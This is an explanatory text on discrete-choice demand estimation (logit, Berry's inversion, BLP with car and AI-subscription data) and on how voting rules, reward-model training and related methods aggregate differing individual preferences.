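Nobody in this population chooses at random or finds any comparison hard. The 39% who like Fruit Snacks best reduce KitKat's share of choices against Fruit Snacks, but most of them prefer KitKat to M&M's.

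Si's test allows for both different tastes and difficult comparisons. It checks whether the shares could come from a mix of people who may each choose somewhat randomly, with the randomness depending only on how far apart the options are in utility. She applied it to the snack data and to an experiment in which people judged the similarity of images. In both, different tastes alone explained the data better than difficult comparisons alone. The explanation based on tastes accounted for more of the real choices and ruled out more of the patterns that random data would produce.

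Suppose instead that 90% choose A over B, 90% choose B over C, but only 60% choose A over C. Then 40% choose C over A, and the three shares around the cycle add up to 2.2. This is more than the limit of 2, so different tastes can't explain them. A single person who clearly prefers A to B and B to C could still produce these shares if she found A and C hard to compare.

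## Estimating tastes from market shares

Analysts who study a whole market often have only each product's sales, price and attributes. Many different populations can produce the same totals, as North Town and South Town did, so analysts assume a particular form for people's utilities, usually a logit or mixed logit model, and look for the tastes that best explain the shares.

### From shares to mean utilities

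Suppose 50% of customers buy nothing, 30% buy A and 20% buy B. As with soup and pie in the fifth section, the logit model gives product j a mean utility δ, relative to buying nothing, of

δⱼ = ln(sⱼ) − ln(s₀),

where sⱼ is the product's share and s₀ is the share of people who buy nothing. This gives ln(30/50) = −0.51 for A and ln(20/50) = −0.92 for B.

The economist Steven Berry proposed this step, now called Berry's inversion, in 1994. Shares depend on prices and attributes through a complicated formula, but a product's mean utility can be a weighted sum of its price and attributes. After the inversion, an analyst can therefore estimate the weights with methods for straight-line relationships.

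The analyst has to decide how many people could have bought something. If A sold 30 units and B sold 20, the figures above are right for 100 potential customers. With 200 potential customers, 75% bought nothing, and the mean utilities fall to −1.61 and −2.01. The gap between A and B is still 0.41, but both now look much worse than buying nothing. *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium* (Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes, 1995) used the number of US households as the size of the market for new cars. The inversion fails for a product that sold nothing, because zero has no logarithm.

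### Hidden quality

A café chain sells a ham sandwich at a price of 1 in one town and 2 in another. In each town half the people buy the sandwich and half buy nothing, so the sandwich's mean utility is zero in both. An analyst who compares the towns finds that price has no effect.

But the chain uses better ham in the second town, which customers value at one unit of utility. The analyst can't see this difference because the data list both products as "ham sandwich". Mean utility is the same in both towns, so the extra 1 in price must lower utility by 1, offsetting the better ham. The true price coefficient is therefore −1, but the naive estimate is zero because it ignores the difference in quality.

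To allow for this, analysts write mean utility as

δⱼ = β·xⱼ − α·pⱼ + ξⱼ,

where x lists the recorded attributes, p is the price and ξ is hidden quality, meaning everything else that makes a product more or less popular on average. For cars, Berry and colleagues mention style, prestige and reputation. Sellers usually know about these things and charge for them, so ξ and p tend to rise together.

Earlier studies of market totals often left ξ out. Without it, only sampling error can explain why observed shares differ from the model's predictions. Because national sales figures cover so many households, sampling error is tiny, and a statistical test would almost certainly reject any such model.

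### Instruments

An instrument is something that changes a product's price but has no connection with its hidden quality. Suppose the café chain also sells both versions of the sandwich in two towns far from its kitchen, where delivery adds 1 to the price:

| Town | Hidden quality | Price | Mean utility | Share buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, ordinary ham | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Near, better ham | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
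| Far, ordinary ham | 1 | 2 | −1 | 27% |
| Far, better ham | 2 | 3 | −1 | 27% |

A straight line fitted to price and mean utility across the four towns has a slope of −0.5, half the true effect. The analyst can instead compare the near towns with the far ones. In the far towns, the average price is 1 higher and the average mean utility is 1 lower, so the estimate is −1/1 = −1. This works because the far towns get the same mix of ham as the near ones.

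If the chain sent better ham to the far towns, worth an extra 0.5, mean utility there would be −0.5 and the estimate would again be wrong, at −0.5. An instrument can also be too weak. If delivery added only 0.05 to the price, a chance difference of 0.05 in average quality could make the estimate 0 or −2.

Delivery costs, wages and ingredient prices are common instruments. They fail when higher costs reflect higher quality, as when a café pays higher wages to get better cooks.

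Some researchers use the price of the same product in other cities, because a rise in the maker's costs affects its price everywhere. But a national advertising campaign can raise demand in all the cities at once, and the prices would then rise together for a reason unrelated to costs.

Berry and colleagues used the attributes of competing cars as instruments for price, because a car with many close rivals has to sell at a smaller markup over cost than a car with few. For each attribute, such as size, the instruments were the car's own value, the total for the same company's other models and the total for all other companies' models. This approach assumes that hidden quality is unrelated to the recorded attributes. A company that gives its largest cars the best styling would violate this assumption, and Berry and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption holds only if companies design their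 cars in very specific ways. Many of the totals also rose and fell together, so they provided less information than the same number of unrelated totals would have.

Using instruments changed the estimates from the car data considerably. Without them, the plain logit model gave a price coefficient of −0.089 per $1,000 and implied that air conditioning and more power for a given weight both made a car slightly less attractive. With instruments, the price coefficient was −0.216, and both features made a car more attractive. In a logit model, a car's price elasticity is roughly its price times this coefficient, so demand is inelastic for any car below about $11,200 on the first estimate and $4,600 on the second. A company that faces inelastic demand could earn more by raising its price, so few cars should have inelastic demand. The first estimate implied inelastic demand for 1,494 of the 2,217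 cars, and the second for only 22.

Hidden quality makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are, but other errors can make them look more sensitive. If a shop advertises a product in the same week that it cuts the price, an analyst may credit the price cut with all the extra sales. This may partly explain the gap between ordinary and random grocery prices in the second section.

### The Berry-Levinsohn-Pakes method

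Instruments correct the price coefficient, but they don't solve the plain logit model's red-bus problem. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes therefore let tastes vary between people, as in a mixed logit model, and estimated the variation from market totals. Economists call their method BLP. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Draw a few hundred or more simulated consumers. Each has an income and, for every attribute, a random number from a bell curve that says how far their taste for it is from the average.
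2. Guess how widely tastes for each attribute vary and how strongly people react to price.
3. Find the mean utilities at which the simulated consumers' purchases match the observed market shares.
4. Subtract the part of each mean utility that the recorded attributes explain. What remains is the product's hidden quality.
5. Form the moments. To do this, multiply each product's hidden quality by each instrument and average over all products. If the instruments have no connection with hidden quality, these averages should be close to zero.
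6. Change the guess from step 2 and repeat steps 3 to 5 until the averages are as close to zero as possible.

Step 3 replaces Berry's inversion, because there is no simple formula once tastes vary. The computer starts with any mean utilities, predicts the shares and applies the correction

new δⱼ = old δⱼ + ln(observed share) − ln(predicted share).

Berry and colleagues prove that repeating this always leads to the one set of mean utilities that fits.

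We can try it on the example with shares of 30% for A and 20% for B. Suppose half the customers get 2 more utility from A than the average customer does, and the other half get 2 less. Everyone has the same taste for B, apart from the usual logit noise. If we start from the plain logit's answers, the corrections go like this:

| Corrections made | Mean utility of A | Mean utility of B | Predicted share of A | Predicted share of B |
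|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.51 | −0.92 | 40.7% | 16.9% |
| 1 | −0.82 | −0.75 | 36.4% | 20.4% |
| 2 | −1.01 | −0.77 | 34.0% | 20.9% |
| In the end | −1.36 | −0.92 | 30.0% | 20.0% |

A product can outsell another even if its mean utility is lower. People buy whatever they like best, so a product that half the customers love and half dislike can sell more than one that everybody finds acceptable. A large market share may therefore mean that people like a product on average or that they disagree about it.

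In the car study, price enters utility as α·ln(income − price), so an extra dollar matters more to poorer households. For a $10,000 car, a small price rise lowers the utility of a household with a $20,000 income nine times as much as that of one with a $100,000 income. Berry and colleagues took the income distribution from a government survey, so they didn't have to estimate it from car sales.

They also assumed that each company sets the prices that maximize its profit given its rivals' prices. The estimated demand then implies a markup for every car, and subtracting the markup from the price gives the cost of making it. These costs supply further moment conditions, which make the estimates more precise. But if the companies had colluded, the model would have counted part of their markups as cost.

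### What the car data showed

The data covered nearly every car model sold in the United States from 1971 to 1990, with one entry per model per year and 2,217 entries in total. The attributes were size, power relative to weight, miles per dollar of gasoline and whether air conditioning was standard.

The estimates differ most from those of the plain logit model on what buyers do when the price of their car rises. This table gives the share of a car's lost buyers who don't buy any other new car, along with the markup from the full model, in 1983 dollars:

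| Car, 1990 | Buy no new car, plain logit | Buy no new car, BLP | Markup, BLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda 323 | 91% | 27% | $801 |
| Honda Accord | 90% | 22% | $1,992 |
| Cadillac Seville | 91% | 17% | $7,500 |
| Lexus LS400 | 91% | 10% | $9,030 |
| BMW 735i | 91% | 10% | $10,975 |

About 90% of households buy no new car in a given year, so the plain logit model predicts that about 90% of the buyers any car loses will buy no new car at all. It treats someone who has decided against a Lexus like a household that never considered a new car. In the BLP model, people who were going to buy a Lexus tend to have high incomes and a strong taste for cars like it, so most of them buy a similar car instead. Berry and colleagues thought even their own figures for lost buyers who buy no new car seemed "a bit large".

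The same model ranks rivals sensibly. If the price of the Lexus rises by $1,000, the BMW's sales rise by 0.34%, the Cadillac Seville's by 0.26% and the Mazda 323's by 0.002%. In a plain logit model, all three percentages would be equal. The logit also gives nearly the same markup for every car, between $4,630 and $4,805, even after correcting for hidden quality.

Tastes for some attributes varied a lot across households. The average household had no clear preference about miles per dollar (estimate −0.12, standard error 0.32), but the standard deviation of that taste across households was 1.05 (standard error 0.27). The model implies that making the Mazda 10% cheaper to run would raise its sales by about 10%, while the same improvement would not change the BMW's sales.

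Most of the evidence for these results in the 1995 study is that they are plausible. The study had no record of what any Lexus buyer would have bought instead. It also used list prices, which may differ from what people paid.

### What totals leave uncertain

Return to the market where 50% buy nothing, 30% buy A and 20% buy B. Suppose now that customers differ in how much they like both products, perhaps because A and B are both coffee. Half get 2 more utility than average from either one, and half get 2 less. With mean utilities of −0.51 and −0.92, this population produces exactly the same shares as the plain logit model with the same mean utilities. The two models disagree about what happens if A disappears:

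| | B's share without A | A's buyers who switch to B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same tastes | 29% | 29% |
| Half like coffee more, half less | 40% | 66% |

An analyst can't tell from one market's shares which model is right. If A isn't on sale in a second town and B's share there is 40%, that is evidence that people's tastes differ, provided the two towns are otherwise alike. Estimates of how much tastes vary therefore depend on differences in the range of products over time or between places. Using car data, Berry and colleagues found it much harder to separate average tastes from variation in tastes when they had one year of data rather than twenty.

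The bell curves in step 1 are a further assumption. Steven Berry and the economist Philip Haile later proved that, with enough suitable instruments for shares as well as prices, market data can determine how demand responds to prices without assuming bell curves. This requires a great deal of independent variation in prices and products, which few datasets have. This approach also doesn't reveal which tastes go together in the same person.

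Asking people for their second choice is a more direct way to learn about substitution. If a survey of A's buyers finds that 42% would otherwise have bought B, then tastes for coffee in the example vary by about 1 in each direction, rather than 0 or 2. An analyst can add this to step 5 by requiring that 42% of the simulated buyers of A have B as their second choice, a kind of condition economists call a micro-moment. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (2004), in *Differentiated Products Demand Systems from a Combination of Micro and Macro Data*, used the second choices of car buyers and obtained good estimates of substitution. Survey answers about second choices are stated preferences, so they depend on buyers knowing what they would have done.

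Demographic data can also provide micro-moments. If a survey shows that Lexus buyers earn three times as much as Mazda buyers, the simulated Lexus buyers should too. Matching this ratio helps to estimate how price sensitivity varies with income. Records of individual purchases add further information because they show who bought what and, if they follow people over time, who switched.

Data on individual purchases don't solve the problem of hidden quality. If the better ham sandwich costs more, an analyst with a full record of every customer's lunches will still underestimate the effect of price. She can estimate a separate mean utility for each product, but she still needs an instrument to work out how much of it is due to price. Individual data may also be too sparse to estimate the mean utilities. The largest detailed public survey available to Berry and colleagues in 1995 recorded about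 500 new-car purchases a year, spread over more than 100 models.

The search in step 6 may also stop at a guess that is better than similar guesses but not the best overall. In *Best Practices for Differentiated Products Demand Estimation with PyBLP*, Conlon and Gortmaker (2020) ran simulations and repeated earlier studies, and found that this seldom happens when the data contain enough information about tastes. PyBLP is their software for the method.

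### Demand for paid AI services

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) applies related methods to subscriptions such as ChatGPT and Claude. It uses 114 billion card transactions by 174 million US consumers from January 2021 to April 2026. The main analysis keeps only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, to avoid counting people who mostly pay with some other card. This leaves 82 million people, according to *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026).

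In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, with 2.4% paying OpenAI and 0.5% paying Anthropic. Nearly all subscribers had basic plans costing $30 a month or less. Only 20% to 45% of a provider's customers were still paying after a year, and customers switched more often when companies released major new models.

A household in the car model buys at most one car, but a person can subscribe to several AI services. Egan and colleagues therefore built on a model that the economist Matthew Gentzkow published in 2007, in which people choose among combinations of products. For two services X and Y, the idea is

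utility of both = utility of X + utility of Y + Γ.

If Γ is positive, each service makes the other more useful, and if it's negative, they partly substitute for each other. For example, if X and Y are each worth 3 on their own and Γ = −2, someone who already has X gains only 1 by adding Y.

Suppose 10% of people pay for AI service X, 10% pay for AI service Y and 5% pay for both. If the two decisions were unrelated, only 1% would pay for both. Either X and Y work well together, or some people are keen on AI in general and buy both. Following the same people over time can help distinguish these explanations. Someone who cancels X becomes more likely to cancel Y if the services work well together, but has more reason to keep Y if they are substitutes bought by enthusiasts.

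Egan and colleagues found that people differ greatly in how much they value AI but have much weaker preferences between providers. A 凤凰网 news report, *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), gives a correlation of 0.89 between people's preferences for OpenAI and for Anthropic. Many people still pay for more than one service. In Lisa (2026), *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, the lawyer Jonathan Gropper compares them to a mechanic who owns several types of screwdriver. But Egan and colleagues found that paying for more than one service had become less common as the services' abilities grew, and that people increasingly treated them as substitutes.

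Faisal (2026) estimates in *Harvard Study* that a 10% price rise would reduce demand by 46%. A provider with 100 subscribers at $20 a month would keep 54 of them at $22, and its monthly revenue would fall from $2,000 to $1,188. The elasticity is −4.6, close to the −4.8 that Berry and colleagues estimated for the 1990 Honda Accord. For a company that sells one product and sets its price to maximize current profit, this elasticity implies a markup of 1/4.6, or about 22% of the price. The formula wouldn't apply to a company that charges less now in order to grow.

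As with the sandwiches, the accuracy of the estimate depends on why prices changed and by how much. If providers introduce more expensive plans along with better models, people will look less sensitive to price than they are. If prices hardly change, the estimate has to rely on the statistical model's other assumptions, such as how providers set prices. An elasticity for one provider also includes customers who move to a rival, so it doesn't measure how many people would stop paying if all four raised their prices together.

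The outside option is unusual here because people who pay nothing can often use a free version of the same service. Part of the measured price sensitivity may therefore reflect how good the free versions are. If a provider made its free version worse, more people might accept a higher price for the paid one. Free versions also make the low retention rates ambiguous. The rates fit the view that customers see the services as interchangeable, but a person who cancels may also have gone back to a free version or lost interest, and card records don't show which.

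The records leave out business accounts and may miss subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app stores. They also end before the GPT-6 and Claude 5 models came out. Egan and colleagues expect competition to keep prices down as long as the services remain similar in quality, but they note that a provider might be able to charge more if rivals couldn't match its quality.

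## Combining individual tastes into a population preference

In a survey about two options, A and B, 80% of the respondents are young and 20% are old. Of the young respondents, 70% choose A, while 20% of the old ones do. A wins in the sample, with 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. But if young and old people each make up half of the population, A would get 45%, and most people would prefer B.

### Correcting the sample

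Analysts can fix this by reweighting. They weight each respondent by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the young and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the old. Among 100 respondents, the 56 young people who chose A now count as 35 and the 4 old people who chose A count as 10, for a total of 45.

The corrected figure depends heavily on the answers of 20 old people. If two more of them had chosen A, it would have risen by 5 points. The 100 weighted answers are roughly as precise as 64 unweighted ones. Reweighting also can't help if the survey reached no old people, or if the old people who answer surveys have different tastes from those who don't. The analyst also has to decide whose preferences matter, which can't be determined from the data. For example, a bus company could weight its survey to match its current passengers or everyone in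 the town.

Even with a perfect sample, someone may have to decide how to weigh small gains for many people against large losses for a few. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. A chatbot trained on their choices mentions the grant less often, which slightly helps most students and badly hurts a few. Reweighting will help if low-income students are underrepresented among the customers, but not if they really are a small minority.

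### Four rules for one lunch

Seven colleagues have to order one dish for all of them. This table gives each person's utility for the three dishes, on a scale we assume for now is comparable between people, and the utility each loses per extra unit of price:

| Colleagues | Dish A | Dish B | Dish C | Price coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Two | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One, with allergies | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |

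Four common rules give three different dishes:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority comparisons won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda points | 8 | 9 | 4 | B |
| Average utility | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.71 | C |
| Summed willingness to pay | 40 | 30 | 24 | A |

Majority comparison needs only each person's choice from each pair. A beats both B and C by four votes to three, which makes it the Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others head to head. A group may have no Condorcet winner. Suppose Ana ranks A above B above C, Ben ranks B above C above A, and Cara ranks C above A above B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so the group's preferences form a cycle even though each person's are consistent.

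The Borda count needs full rankings. With three options, each person gives 2 points to their favorite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. B wins here because nobody ranks it last. People can also manipulate this rule. If three of the four who like A falsely ranked B last, the scores would be 8 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C, and A would win.

Average utility takes account of how much each person cares, so the colleague with allergies makes C win. The best-known argument for this rule is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a group preference must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if the group ranks gambles by expected utility and is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is.

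Suppose a coin toss would give either Ana or Ben a utility of 1 and the other 0, while a sure alternative would give each of them 0.5. Both are indifferent between the two options, so the conditions require the group to be indifferent too. Adding their utilities gives both options the same value. Someone who cares about equality could reject the second condition because the coin toss always leaves one person with nothing.

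Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't supply the weights. Equal weights, which seem fair, mean little unless people's utilities are on the same scale. Suppose Ana prefers A to B by 1 and Ben prefers B to A by 2, so the sum favors B. If we tripled Ana's utilities, they would describe all her choices equally well, including her choices between gambles, but the sum would favor A.

One way to fix the scale is to score each person's favorite option 1 and their least favorite 0. At lunch, B would then win with a total of 4.1, against 4 for A and 2 for C. This method assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, which is plainly wrong for the colleague with allergies. The logit model instead sets the scale by the noise in people's choices. The tourists in the fifth section, who had the same tastes as the regulars but twice the noise, would then count half as much as the regulars, only because they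 hardly looked at the menu.

Willingness to pay measures each person's gain in money, which avoids comparing utilities between people. It divides the gain in utility by the price coefficient, as in the fifth section, so a utility gain of 1 is worth 1/0.5 = 2 to someone with a coefficient of 0.5 and 1/0.1 = 10 to someone with a coefficient of 0.1. If the utilities are in fact comparable, adding up these amounts gives the second person five times as much weight as the first. People with low price coefficients are often rich, as in the last section's car model.

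The usual defense of this rule is that the winners could compensate the losers. Suppose an option raises the first person's utility by 1, which is worth 2 in money to them, and lowers the second person's utility by 0.5, which is worth 5. The second person could pay the first 3 to give up the option, and both would be better off than if it went ahead. Without that payment, the rule favors the second person, even though the option would have raised average utility.

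### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based only on rankings can meet a short list of modest requirements. With at least two people and three options, the rule must turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking. It must also satisfy these conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y.
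- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority comparison fails because it can produce cycles. The Borda count fails the second condition. If the restaurant stops serving C, A beats B by four points to three, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, gives a weaker condition that the Borda count meets, which lets the group's choice between X and Y also depend on how many options each person ranks between them. In effect, the Borda count uses that number as a rough measure of how strongly someone prefers X to Y, but the measure is poor when the list of options is arbitrary.

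The theorem doesn't rule out averaging utilities, because an average uses comparisons between people that rankings don't contain. The economist Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains even with numerical utilities if each person's numbers are on a separate scale. Summed willingness to pay uses money as the common scale.

The other way to avoid the problem is to limit how people's preferences can differ. For example, colleagues choosing an office temperature might each have an ideal and like other temperatures less the further they are from it. Majority comparison then can't produce a cycle. If the ideals are 18, 20 and 23 degrees, a majority prefers 20 to every alternative. But few choices have options that can be arranged along a single line like this.

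### Pooling choices is also a rule

An analyst who fits one logit model to everybody's choices may not intend to apply any of these rules. But the model produces one utility per option from people who disagree, so it still combines their preferences somehow.

Suppose 70% of people gain 1 from an option, compared with the status quo, and 30% lose 4. The average change is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. If each person follows a logit model, they choose like this:

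| | Share of people | Change in utility | Chance of choosing the option | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 70% | +1 | 73.1% | +23.1 points |
| Losers | 30% | −4 | 1.8% | −48.2 points |
| Average | | −0.5 | 51.7% | +1.7 points |

The option gets 51.7% of the choices, so the pooled model gives it a utility of ln(51.7/48.3) = +0.07. This utility has the wrong sign because a choice probability can't move more than 50 percentage points from 50%. The losers lose four times as much as the winners gain, but their choice probability moves only about twice as far from 50%. If they lost 400 instead of 4, the option would still get 51.2% of the choices.

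This example is adapted from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025). The paper also shows that, when the differences between options follow a bell curve, the pooled estimate is a weighted average of people's tastes that gives less weight to people whose choices are more predictable. The people who care most therefore have the least influence relative to the strength of their preferences. Asking people for numerical ratings would avoid this, since Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an ordinary least-squares fit to people's utilities recovers the average. But ratings bring back the problem that one person's 8 may not mean the same as another's.

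With more than two options, the pooled model has a familiar winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks options by their Borda count, which they define as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the option to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof is short. As the fifth section showed, at the maximum of the likelihood the model's predictions match the observed totals. For each option a, this means

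Σ_b 1/(1 + e^(−[û(a) − û(b)])) = Σ_b (share who choose a over b),

where û is the fitted utility. The left side is larger for options with a higher û, so the option that wins most often overall must have the highest û. The result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a utility for each option that the model can set freely.

If the seven colleagues always choose according to their rankings, a model trained on their choices ranks B first. It predicts that 55% of them would choose B over A, though only three of the seven do. The model can rank B first even when A has a higher average utility. Suppose the allergies disappear, so that the seventh colleague's utility for C is 2, and the four who like A value it at 3. A now has the highest average utility, and a majority still prefers it to each rival. But nobody's ranking has changed, so the model still ranks B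 first.

The winner can also depend on how often people compare each pair. If the colleagues compared A with B far more often than they compared either with C, the same model would put A first. And if the model can't set each utility freely, it may do worse than the Borda count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues for models in which an option's utility is a weighted sum of its features. Such a model, fitted with any of the usual loss functions, can rank one option above another even when everyone prefers the second.

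Developers of language models pool choices in this way when they train reward models, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) stresses that every such training objective is a collective decision rule. Choices can conflict because people were given different instructions, as well as because their tastes differ. In one public dataset, people chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful response in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained on the harmlessness half and 25% for one trained on both.

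They then trained a model to predict a range of possible rewards for each response. A wide range suggests disagreement that a single number would not show. When they scored each response by the bottom of its range, the preference for harmful answers fell to 13%, while accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%. This rule is cautious, though, and would also penalize a response that most people love and a few dislike.

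### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use a method's distortion to measure how much average utility it can lose. Distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population for which this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means the method achieves the highest possible average utility for every population. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that everyone chooses according to a logit model that multiplies utilities by the same number β, so a larger β means less noisy choices.

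Some distortion is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison, however many people take part. For example, suppose β = 5 and just under 20% of people get a utility of 1 from one special option and 0 from everything else. The rest get 0 from the special option and 0.1 from every other option. The first group nearly always chooses the special option, and the second group rejects it 62% of the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of options splits 50–50 and no method can identify the special option. Yet its average utility is about 0.20, compared with about 0.08 for every other option.

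Making the majority's utilities even smaller pushes this ratio up towards

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. The formula compares the slope of the choice curve at zero with its average slope up to a difference of 1. Because the curve is steepest at zero, small preferences affect choices more, per unit of utility, than large ones do.

Gölz and colleagues compare reward-model training with Nash learning, which looks for a mix of options that no other mix beats in head-to-head choices. For the seven colleagues, that means always choosing A. For Ana, Ben and Cara's cycle, it means choosing each option a third of the time. When β is large, the distortions are roughly:

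| Method | Free to choose any option | Must stay close to a starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model training | between β and β²/4 | can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | β/2 | β/2 |

The last column matters because developers usually limit how far training can move a language model from its earlier version. A population with β = 10 shows what can go wrong. Nearly everyone gets a utility of 1 from option c, 0.1 from a and 0 from b, but 2 people in 10,000 get 1 from b and 0 from the others. Suppose people almost always compare a or b with c. Then b beats c about 2.5 times in 10,000, because of the few people who prefer it, and a beats c about 2.2 times. The reward model therefore scores b above a. If the starting model almost never produces c and training has to keep it that way, training moves the model towards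 b, which has an average utility of 0.0002, when a would have given 0.1.

The exponential result depends on people comparing options that the model would hardly ever produce. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) find that if reward training caps extreme rewards and both options in every comparison come from the starting model, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for Nash learning. The exponential result is therefore mostly a reason for developers to be careful about how they collect comparisons.

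These figures all describe the worst population, so they don't show which method does better for a typical one. For the seven colleagues, Nash learning selects A, which gives a lower average utility than B, the option reward training selects.

### Asking the same person again

Observing repeated choices by the same person can recover information about preferences that single choices lose. If everyone in the 70/30 example made the same choice many times, an analyst would see that 70% of people take the option 73% of the time and the rest take it 1.8% of the time. Converting each person's share to log-odds gives +1 for the first group and −4 for the second, and averaging across everyone gives the correct −0.5. The pooled model gives a different result because it averages the shares before converting them.

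With only a few repeats, someone may choose the same way every time, and the log-odds are then infinite. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, replace the log-odds of W wins in d comparisons with

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W)),

where an empty sum counts as zero. Someone who takes the option in four of five comparisons scores (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) − 1 = 1.08. In the 70/30 example, the average score is +0.02 with four comparisons per person and −0.003 with five, so five is just enough to get the sign right, given enough people.

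Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two options, and that no method can do better. They treat each repeat as an independent draw, but a person who sees the same two texts five times will probably remember her first answer. Repeats are also rare in practice. LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had collected 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users by January 2024, fewer than three each, and those votes were mostly on different prompts.

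Rankings also provide information about individuals. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that identifying the hidden types in a population of raters requires rankings of three or more responses, rather than choices between two.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues use only one choice per person and assume that people's utilities for an option are spread symmetrically around the average, so that a utility 2 above the average is as common as one 2 below it. Mixed logit models in which tastes follow a bell curve satisfy this assumption.

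Under symmetry, the option with the higher average utility gets most of the choices. If two options have the same average, the people who lean toward each one balance out, and the choices split 50–50. Raising one option's average makes everyone more likely to choose it, so its share rises above half. For example, if half the people prefer A by 3 and half prefer B by 1, A's average advantage is 1 and it gets 61% of the choices.

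The sign estimator therefore looks for utilities that rank the chosen option above the rejected one as often as possible, regardless of how far apart their utilities are. Developers can use it by changing the loss function in their usual training. The number of misranked pairs is hard to minimize exactly, so in practice they have to minimize a smooth approximation.

The ordinary pooled model can give wrong estimates even when tastes are symmetric. Suppose half the people value an option's first feature at 2 and its second at −1, while the other half value them at 0 and 1. The second feature's average value is zero. But the first half have stronger preferences, so their choices are more predictable. The pooled model underweights these choices and therefore estimates a positive value for the second feature.

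Aouad and colleagues tested both methods on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. The language model GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one response over the other in 43,834 pairs. Ordinary reward training disagreed with the personas' average utility on about 12% of the pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8%. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between personas, the disagreement rates rose to 18% and 11%. The sign estimator also did better than a latent-class method that tracked who made which choices.

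The personas' tastes weren't exactly symmetric, so the method can tolerate some departure from its assumption. But a language model supplied all the preferences, and the personas' choice probabilities typically differed by only about 10 percentage points. Real people may disagree more, and less symmetrically.

The sign estimator fails in the 70/30 example because the disagreement is lopsided. The average change is −0.5, with 70% of people 1.5 above it and 30% of people 3.5 below it. With only two options, the estimator picks whichever one gets the majority of choices. Here it picks the option that gets 51.7%, even though the average change is negative. It would fail the low-income students in the Pell Grant example for the same reason.

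### Different options for different groups

The colleagues had to share one lunch, but a chatbot can give different answers to different people. If an analyst knows who would gain from the option in the 70/30 example, she can give it only to them, which makes the average change +0.7.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a method for combining individual tastes when groups overlap. Ten overlapping groups can form more than 1,000 combinations, so treating each combination separately would soon leave too little data. The method instead keeps one mix of options for each group and serves each person a blend of their groups' mixes. After each comparison a person makes, it adjusts the mixes for all of that person's groups.

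With enough data, each group's distortion, measured against the best single mix for that group, is at most the limit that Gölz and colleagues found for a whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favorite, and the model is allowed to serve it, the group's distortion approaches 1. These guarantees require only one comparison per person, but the analyst must name the groups in advance and know who belongs to each.

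The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, which they used to simulate one comparison per person. The six groups included everyone together and groups based on age, coffee expertise and having children. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with the method and 1.28 with Nash learning, which learns a single mix for everyone. Serving a coffee at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning did worse for that group than random choice.

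The test treats one person's rating as comparable with another's, and the researchers chose the groups after looking at some of the ratings. The guarantee also covers only each group's average. If 70% of a named group gain 1 from an option and 30% lose 4, the original problem recurs within that group. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead maximize average utility subject to a limit on how much any person or group may lose, which would protect that 30%. But to apply this limit, an analyst has to estimate each person's or group's losses on a common scale, which pooled choices don't provide.

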